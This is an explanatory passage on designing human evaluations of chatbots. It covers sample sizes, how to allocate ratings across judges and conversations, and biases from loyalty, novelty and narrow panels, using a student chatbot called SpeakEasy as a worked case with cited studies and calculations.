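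Other researchers object that a group of five users can miss many problems. For *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 users and drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of 20 found 95%. By this standard, SpeakEasy's ten participants were a reasonable number for finding faults, although a chatbot may be harder to test than the software in that study.

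The formula can overestimate how many problems users will find, because 31% is an average over all the problems. Suppose that half of a chatbot's faults each affect 60% of users, and the other half each affect 2%. The average is 31%, so the formula predicts that five users will find 84% of the faults. They would find about 99% of the common faults but only 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall. Ten users would find 59%.

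Open-domain chatbots probably have many rare faults because users can say anything. Everyone who buys something from a website goes through the same checkout page, but SpeakEasy's reply about crying appears only if someone mentions crying. Developers can make up for this by telling participants what to try. If they ask two of the ten people to mention a bad day, the chatbot has at least two chances to respond badly. The developers then can't use those conversations to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter the fault.

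Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues (2019), in *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot*, tested the five-user rule on WeightMentor, a chatbot that helps people maintain weight loss. Thirty adults carried out set tasks while thinking aloud, and found 53 different problems between them. New problems kept appearing until 26 to 29 people had been tested. If the people who found the most problems had gone first, 21 would have been enough; in the reverse order, it would have taken all 30. The researchers conclude that finding almost all the problems takes about 26 people.

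Holmes and colleagues' figure of 26 users contradicts Nielsen less directly than it seems to, because it is the number needed to find almost all the problems, whereas Nielsen's five users were supposed to find 85% of them. But Holmes and colleagues could count only the problems that their 30 participants found, so 26 is too low if more participants would have found others.

People can rate a chatbot very highly and still find many problems with it. WeightMentor's participants found 53 problems but gave it an average of 84.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, for which the average score is about 68. SpeakEasy's participants all gave it 5 for meeting their expectations, then described how it ignored their questions.

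### Spending a larger budget

Before running most of their experiments, Liu, Lange and colleagues calculated how many judgements they needed, which they say was rare in chatbot research. They compared four chatbots based on GPT-2. Crowd workers chatted for at least ten turns and judged the possible replies at each turn, and the reply they chose usually continued the conversation. The researchers wanted 80% power to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in how often workers chose each chatbot's reply.

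| What workers do at each turn | Turns needed |
|---|---|
| Approve or reject one chatbot's reply | 126 |
| Pick the better of two replies | 196 |
| Pick the best of four replies | 430 |
| Mark every suitable reply out of four | 445 |
| Mark every suitable reply out of two | 667 |

These numbers refer to differences of more than one size. The figure of 196 matches the standard calculation for telling a 60–40 split from an even one, so the true gap between the two chatbots in that case is 20 points. The figure of 126 is for comparing one chatbot's approval rate with a fixed standard of 80%.

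At about ten turns per conversation, 196 choices took only around 20 conversations. Ten students could manage that with two conversations each. But 20 choices by one person are worth less than single choices by 20 people. Someone who loves jokes will tend to pick the funnier chatbot every time. A common correction is:

effective number of choices = total choices ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of choices per person, and r is the correlation between choices by the same person. If ten people make 20 choices each and r is only 0.05, their 200 choices give about as much information as 103 independent ones. Liu, Lange and colleagues treated turns as independent. They checked whether workers kept choosing the same chatbot from one turn to the next, and found no consistent sign of it.

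Rating one chatbot at a time, as SpeakEasy's participants did, worked worst. The researchers had 11 to 13 conversations for each chatbot, about as many as SpeakEasy had. Workers approved 94% of the smallest model's replies, compared with 83% to 87% for the other three. But when workers saw its replies next to those of a larger model with the same training, they chose the larger model's more often, whichever method they used. The researchers suspect that some workers had approved everything. Researchers studying a single chatbot can't easily tell such workers from people who liked every reply.

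Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for comparing two systems by preference. If a share p of people prefer one of them, detecting this with 90% power takes about:

n = 2.63 ÷ (p − 0.5)²

Detecting a preference of 60% takes 263 judgements, more than the 196 above only because Lee asks for higher power. Detecting a preference of 56% takes 731. Clear differences take far fewer. In half of the well-sampled pairs of models in Chatbot Arena, at least 82% of voters preferred one model, and 26 votes are enough to detect a preference that large.

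Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate p. If the full study would cost too much, developers can use a fixed set of prompts chosen to bring out differences, or report that they had too few judgements, but they shouldn't report that the two systems are equally good. Lee assumes that the judgements are independent and leaves out ties, so real studies may need more judgements.

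These rules give a total number of judgements but don't say how to divide them between judges and conversations. For a chatbot's average score, the error has three parts:

error variance = variance between judges ÷ number of judges + variance between conversations ÷ number of conversations + remaining variance ÷ number of ratings

Suppose that these variances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and that a developer can pay for 100 ratings.

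| Arrangement | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 judges, each rating a different conversation | 0.02 | 0.14 points |
| 10 judges, all rating the same 10 conversations | 0.11 | 0.33 points |
| 1 judge rating 100 conversations | 0.515 | 0.72 points |
| 100 judges rating 1 conversation | 0.515 | 0.72 points |

Using a new judge for every conversation gives the best estimate of the average rating, but makes it impossible to measure agreement between judges. SpeakEasy's evaluation used this design. A developer who can collect 100 ratings could compromise by having 80 conversations rated once and a second person rate 20 of them.

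Studies of other tasks fit this pattern. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, for machine translation, rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses language models as judges. With a single judge, reliability levelled off at between 0.60 and 0.79 on four benchmarks, however many items it rated. On three of them, two judges who rated 30 items were more reliable than one judge could be with any number. On the fourth, one judge needed 153 items to match them.

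In a much larger study of computer-generated speech, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of seven systems from more than 1,900 listeners in India. They found that 100 to 200 listeners would have produced nearly the same ranking, using about 500 to 1,000 sentences depending on the number of systems. The ranking stabilised with less data than the exact scores did, so small gaps between adjacent systems were still uncertain.

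Other research recommends collecting many ratings of each item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough for a reliable comparison, but usually with more than ten people rating each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) also found that adding raters often helped more than adding items. Both studies are about how well a model's answers match people's, which is a different task from estimating an average score.

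Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show that the best number of ratings per item can depend heavily on the measure used. They drew simulated samples from real ratings of whether texts were unsafe, toxic or offensive, and tested whether each sample could distinguish a model that answered as people did from a copy with some of its answers changed at random. For toxic comments, one rating per item was best for measuring whether the model matched the most common answer, while 20 were best for measuring how closely it matched the whole spread of answers.

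Earlier calculations treated every rating as independent, although the same people rate many items. Allowing for this raised the best number of raters from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments, and from 40 to 100 for a set of conversations rated for safety. It also raised the total number of ratings needed for the toxic comments by two to five times on most measures.

A developer with ten judges faces the same choice when measuring how interesting a chatbot is, although none of these ratings covered that. The developer should give each judge a different conversation to estimate how interesting users find the chatbot on average, but have all ten rate the story about the monks to find out whether people disagree about whether it is interesting.

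## Who the judges are: friends, students, experts and the wider public

SpeakEasy's ten judges were peers of one of its developers, not a random sample of its potential users, which could have biased all their ratings in the same direction.

### Errors that more judges don't remove

A panel's average can differ from the average that all users would give for two reasons. The panel may happen to include a few unusually strict or generous people, which is random error. Or the way the developer found the judges may tend to make the scores too high or too low, which is bias. If the judges' random errors are independent, the two combine as follows, where n is the number of judges:

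expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n

Suppose a developer's friends rate a chatbot half a point too high on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

| Friends on the panel | Bias² | Variance ÷ n | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.59 points |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.51 points |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.50 points |

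Asking a hundred times as many friends reduces the typical error by less than a tenth of a point. The average rating from four people picked at random from the chatbot's users would have no bias and an expected squared error of 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, so they would do as well as the thousand friends.

A larger panel of friends also makes the wrong answer look more certain. If users would give the chatbot 3.8 on average, the friends will give it about 4.3. With ten friends, the 95% confidence interval typically runs from 3.6 to 5.0, which includes the users' average. With a thousand, it typically narrows to between 4.24 and 4.36, which excludes 3.8.

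Random error can matter more than bias. If the friends are only 0.2 points too generous, bias adds 0.04 to the expected squared error, while random error with ten judges adds 0.10. Doubling the panel would then reduce the error slightly more than removing the bias.

A developer can estimate random error from how widely the ratings spread, but the spread doesn't show a bias that all the judges share. To detect that bias, the developer needs a second group of judges or a test with a known right answer.

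### Kindness to the developer

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment in Bangalore for *"Yours is Better!"*. An interviewer showed people the same 21-second music video on two identical smartphones, in random order. She told them she was trying to improve video players and that one phone used "my new player". Then she asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

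Only 56 of 200 people gave the right answer, that the two videos looked the same. Another 103 preferred the interviewer's video and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The researchers used two interviewers and two groups of participants, auto rickshaw drivers and students at an elite scientific institute, with 50 people in each combination. One interviewer had grown up in the neighbourhood. The other was a foreigner who needed a translator to talk to the drivers but not to the students.

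| People questioned | Interviewer | Preferred hers | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers | Foreign | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Rickshaw drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 |

The last row is closest to a student project, since both interviewers were graduate students. It has the smallest bias, 1.7 to 1, which could be due to chance. But the two groups of students together preferred the interviewer's video by 49 to 25, which would rarely happen by chance.

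Dell and colleagues then made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer didn't connect herself with either video, 1 student in 50 preferred the bad one. When the foreign interviewer presented it as hers, 10 in 50 did. Among the drivers, the number who preferred the bad video rose from 4 to 27, while 19 still preferred the good one. With the local interviewer, 18 drivers chose the bad video and 29 the good one, so two researchers running the same study could have reached opposite conclusions.

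Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal to participants what a researcher hopes to find. Participants can respond to these cues without lying. The interviewer in Bangalore had asked for honest opinions, and people gave detailed reasons for preferring one of two identical videos. One student praised the preferred video's frame rate and said it had less blur. Dell and colleagues conclude that many participants really believed they saw a difference. If so, asking friends to be honest won't remove the bias, and a thoughtful explanation of a high mark is weak evidence that the mark is right.

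A bias of this size can easily decide a comparison. Suppose a developer tests two equally good versions of a chatbot, and judges choose the one the developer favours 66% of the time, as the students in Bangalore did when they had a preference. With ten judges, the favoured version will get the nine votes it needs for a significant result about 10% of the time, instead of the 1% expected without bias. With 100 judges, it needs only 61 votes and will get them 89% of the time, so the larger study is much more likely to show an improvement that doesn't exist.

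These were two- or three-minute interviews with strangers, all of them men, about a video. Friends who have talked to a chatbot for ten minutes might be kinder, because they want the project to succeed and will see the developer again. But they might also be franker. Dell and colleagues cite research in Kenya in which people admitted lying to interviewers they didn't know, because they distrusted the strangers' motives. They also describe a small American study in which Indian graduate students gave more feedback on a website to an Indian interviewer than to an American one. A panel of peers may therefore avoid the deference the drivers showed the foreign interviewer, but be biased by loyalty to the developer.

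A friend who wants to be kind has no reason to invent a fault, so the report that SpeakEasy replied "I enjoy crying" to someone in tears is more trustworthy than a top mark from the same panel. Dell and colleagues recommend asking for facts instead of opinions where possible. Kindness is less likely to affect the answer to "Did it ignore any of your questions, and which ones?" than the answer to "Were its responses on topic?", and the developer can check the first answer against the log.

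### The appeal of something new

The interviewer in Bangalore called her video player "new" as well as "mine", so the experiment can't separate loyalty from a liking for novelty. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) tested novelty by itself. In the study, 48 people compared two mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which product was labelled "new" and which came first.

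Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labeled "new", depending on the comparison. The label also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. Chatbot ratings depended more on which version a person preferred, and the preferred version scored up to 11.6% higher. Some of that gap may not come from the label. Two conversations with the same chatbot are rarely identical, so people may have preferred the version that happened to give them better answers.

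The "new" label also influenced people who were keen on technology and confident with it. This matters for panels of computer science students, who might expect their experience to protect them. The label also improved performance slightly, as people missed their targets 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse. Better performance by users is therefore not always proof that a new version works better.

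SpeakEasy's judges knew they were trying something new, and much of their praise was for its voice. That enthusiasm has little to do with friendship, since strangers who had never talked aloud to a chatbot might have been just as impressed in 2023. A more representative panel would therefore not necessarily have given lower scores. The same panel might give lower scores now that talking to a chatbot is ordinary.

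Ma and colleagues cite studies of activity trackers, virtual reality and large public displays in which people's interest peaked early and then declined. To check for the same decline with a chatbot, researchers can ask the judges to come back. SpeakEasy recognises returning users, greets them differently and stores their rating of the previous conversation. If the ten peers had talked to it again a week later, the students could have compared each person's two ratings. The later rating would be a better guide to whether students would use the chatbot regularly, though a fall wouldn't prove that novelty had inflated the first rating, because a scripted chatbot also has less left to say the second time.

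The Alexa Prize organisers paid special attention to frequent users for a similar reason. Ram and colleagues explain that people who have talked to the chatbots several times have settled expectations and can compare one chatbot with another. These users are not a neutral sample either, since people who disliked their first conversation may not have returned.

### Judges who resemble the developers

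Impartial, experienced judges can still share the developers' blind spots. SpeakEasy asks users whether exercise is part of their everyday routine, where else they would like to live, and whether they would consider travelling alone. It moves from health to travel by saying how hard it is to eat well on a trip. Ten people aged 20 to 22 from comfortable families could probably answer these questions easily. A student who works nights and has never been abroad might find the same conversation awkward or dull, but nobody on the panel would have reported that.

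Language can cause similar problems. SpeakEasy comments on the user's speaking speed by comparing it with a range of 120 to 150 words a minute, which its developers describe as the average for American conversation. Someone still learning English might speak clearly at 100 words a minute and be told to speak faster. Jin and colleagues' students of Japanese showed that even comprehensibility depends on how well the listener knows the language.

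Familiarity with AI also affects what people notice. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) built an online game in which 397 people listened to short spoken dialogues and decided whether one of the speakers was a person or a machine. Players who knew most about AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew least. Younger players also did better than older ones, while gender and education made little difference. The players chose to join a game with a public leaderboard, so they may not be typical of their age groups. Still, a panel of AI specialists would probably hear artificial qualities in a voice that many other users would miss.

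Players in that game had to recognise a machine, and someone who is good at this won't necessarily find the conversation less interesting. Education made little difference in the game, but it could matter a great deal for whether a judge finds a story about medieval monks worth hearing. A developer can't assume that a finding about one criterion applies to another.

To measure such differences properly, researchers need people from different groups to rate the same conversations. Pandita and colleagues describe a rare example, DICES-350, in which all 123 members of a deliberately diverse group of raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with AI. If older raters call more of the conversations unsafe than younger ones do, the difference can't come from the conversations, because everyone saw the same ones. SpeakEasy's evaluation had only one judge per conversation, so it couldn't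 rule out that differences between groups came from the conversations themselves.

Ten people are too few for such comparisons anyway. With SpeakEasy's six women and four men, and a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the women's and men's average ratings would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so even a gap of a whole point could easily be due to chance.

### The case for asking students

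A student developer could reply that nobody built SpeakEasy for rickshaw drivers or retired engineers. The argument for the peer panel would be:

1. SpeakEasy is for college students.
2. The judges were college students.
3. The ratings that matter are those of the people a system is for.
4. So the judges' ratings are the ones that matter.

Jeon and colleagues chose college students because many of them struggle to express themselves, often because of social anxiety. They cite research in which 44% of students suffered from anxiety during the pandemic. SpeakEasy is meant to let such people practise without the pressure of a human listener. Its main users would therefore be students who find conversation hard, though the developers believe everyone could benefit.

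The third premise is reasonable for some questions. Intended users are the best judges of whether a conversation was interesting and whether they want another. But SpeakEasy also gives advice, and its ten judges were enthusiastic about that too, calling it accurate. A student can say whether advice about transitions was clear, but someone who teaches conversation skills would be a better judge of whether it was right. Intended users may also miss faults they have learned to tolerate.

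The weakest step is from the second premise to the conclusion. The judges were students, but they didn't necessarily represent students in general, just as ten residents of one street don't necessarily represent a city. They were close in age and background, and they all knew a student who was building a chatbot and presumably liked that person enough to help.

Recruiting judges through friendship is a particular problem for SpeakEasy because the panel is most likely to leave out the students the chatbot is supposed to help. Suppose one student has 60 acquaintances on campus and another has 10. If each acquaintance is equally likely to be recruiting judges, the sociable student is six times as likely to be asked. The students who did take part may have enjoyed talking to SpeakEasy because they enjoy talking to anyone.

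Ten students are better judges of small talk for students than ten people picked without regard to the purpose. They are also likely to raise the subjects that other students will raise, which makes them useful for finding a chatbot's faults. But if they give it an average of 4.2 for interest, that figure can't be taken as an estimate of how students in general would rate it.

### Whether a narrow panel can rank chatbots

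A panel may give scores that are too high or too low and still put chatbots in the right order. What matters for a comparison of two chatbots, A and B, is whether the bias is equal for both:

observed difference = true difference + (bias for A − bias for B) + random error

The Alexa Prize collected ratings from the public and from over a thousand Amazon employees who volunteered as judges. Both groups talked to the same 15 chatbots under the same blind conditions. Ram and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the employees' ranking and the public's, although the employees' ratings were 20% lower on average.

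People inside the company rated the chatbots more harshly than outsiders did. They had little reason to be kind, since university teams had built the chatbots. Amazon also asked them a different question, about how coherent and engaging the conversation was. As with the engagement evaluators, the gap could come from the question as easily as from the people. The evaluators' figures were also almost identical, so the two comparisons may not be entirely independent.

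Ji and colleagues object that Amazon didn't publish the data or say how many judgements the correlation was based on. Even with many judgements, a correlation across 15 chatbots is somewhat uncertain, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.98.

Even with a correlation this high, the two groups could also disagree in ways that matter. Suppose the employees had swapped the public's first and second places, its third and fourth, and so on down to thirteenth and fourteenth. The rank correlation would still have been 0.975, higher than the one Ram and colleagues report, but the two groups would have chosen different winners. A narrow panel may therefore be good enough to separate strong chatbots from weak ones, but not to choose between the best two. Amazon used public ratings to choose two of the three finalists, and chose the third using the employees' ratings, other measurements and a review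 of the teams' technical papers.

The result can't be applied directly to a panel like SpeakEasy's, because the Amazon study had about a hundred times as many judges, and they didn't know which team had built which chatbot. If SpeakEasy's peers had compared it with a rival's chatbot and known which was which, loyalty would have raised only SpeakEasy's score. A loyalty bias of 0.5 points would make SpeakEasy appear equal to a rival that was half a point better. In a comparison of two versions of SpeakEasy, loyalty would largely cancel out, but the appeal of something new would still raise the newer version's score.

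More subtly, judges who are alike can favour one chatbot over another because of shared tastes, even without any loyalty to its developers. Suppose students rate a chatbot that jokes about exams 4.5 and one that discusses gardening 3.5, while other adults rate them 3 and 4. A panel of students will reliably prefer the first, even if the developers' names are hidden. That is the right result for a product meant only for students, but not for one meant for everyone.

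### Narrow panels in recent research

Professional researchers use narrow panels too. To check whether a language model was a reliable judge of their speech system, Züfle and colleagues recruited 12 computer science researchers in Europe. The recruits rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of 60 spoken dialogues fitted a description of a situation. The dialogues came from two versions of the system and from the original collection used to train it. Three people rated each dialogue, and the work took each person almost an hour.

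The ratings gave the same order as the language model's, with 4.17 for the original dialogues and 3.00 and 2.68 for the two versions. Every comparison between judges also gave the same order of systems, though the judges agreed only moderately about individual dialogues. The consistent order is encouraging, but one of the three sets was far ahead of the others, and agreement among 12 people with the same profession can't show that other people would agree with them. The narrow panel is easier to defend here than it would be for rating interest, because judging whether a dialogue matches a description depends less on age or taste.

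Li, Gao and colleagues also used specialists, in a part of their study separate from the online game. To find out why spoken AI systems don't sound human, they had people rate dialogues on 18 features, such as rhythm, emotion and excessive agreement. They describe these ratings as crowdsourced, but all 36 annotators were graduate students specialising in AI. The annotators were fluent in both Chinese and English, practised beforehand and didn't know which speakers were machines, all of which helps in noticing small faults. But in the online game, people familiar with AI were better at recognising machines, so the features that gave a system away to this panel may not be the ones that matter most to the public.

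Three experts in human-computer interaction then checked the ratings and changed 29.4% of them, typically by about two points on the five-point scale. Li, Gao and colleagues interpret this as removing noise, but the experts had been told which dialogues involved a machine. Someone who knows that a voice is artificial may hear its pauses as mechanical, much as the people in Bangalore saw a sharper picture on the interviewer's phone. The researchers could have found out how much of the correction was due to expertise by having other experts check the same ratings without knowing which dialogues involved a machine.

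### Quotas, weighting and blind comparison

The simplest way to widen a panel is to set quotas. If half of SpeakEasy's intended users find conversation difficult, the developers could recruit five judges who do and five who don't. A short questionnaire before the test would sort people into the two groups.

Quotas work only for characteristics that the developers think of, and a small panel has room for very few. Two genders, three age groups and two levels of education make 12 combinations, which is more than the number of judges. Quotas also don't stop developers from choosing people they know. If a developer fills a quota for shy people with five shy acquaintances, they may be less shy than students who have no acquaintances.

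If the panel is already complete, the developers can weight the ratings instead. Suppose that the eight outgoing judges on a panel average 4.5 and the two shy ones average 3.5. The plain average is 4.3, but if the two types are equally common among users, each group's average should count for half:

weighted average = 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 4.0

Weighting removes the bias from having too few shy judges, but half the result then depends on two people. With a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the variance of the average rises from 0.10 to 0.16, close to that of an unweighted panel of six. Weighting can't help if the panel has no shy judges, because there are no ratings from them to weight.

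If all ten judges add 0.3 points out of loyalty, weighting leaves the average 0.3 points too high. Weighting also assumes that the two shy judges resemble other shy students, and that the developers know how common shy students are among their users.

Blind comparison deals with loyalty and novelty more directly. Judges try two or more chatbots in random order without knowing who built them or which is newer. Ji and colleagues did this with crowd workers, and Amazon had all its competing chatbots introduce themselves with the same sentence. In the Bangalore study, only 1 student in 50 preferred the worse video when the interviewer had no connection with either video.

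Judges can sometimes tell which chatbot is which even when the labels are hidden. A friend who has heard about the chatbot that wants to live in Barcelona will recognise it, and someone comparing a spoken chatbot with a typed one can guess which one is new. Participants also tend to guess what a study is for when nobody tells them. Developers can ask each judge afterwards which chatbot they thought the developers had made. If most judges guess correctly, the comparison wasn't really blind, although some may have assumed that the better chatbot was their friend's.

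Even a perfectly blind comparison doesn't remove the effect of tastes the judges share. It measures the difference between chatbots, not how much users in general would like either one. Correcting for each judge's strictness doesn't help, because it only removes differences between judges.

The easiest improvement for a course project might be for teams to swap judges. If every team recruits ten people and sends them to test another team's chatbot, the judges no longer rate a friend's work, and no team has to recruit more people or pay anyone. The judges would still be students of about the same age at the same university. A team that also wanted to reach students who dislike conversation could ask the campus counselling service to pass on an invitation, and let those students test the chatbot without a developer in the room.
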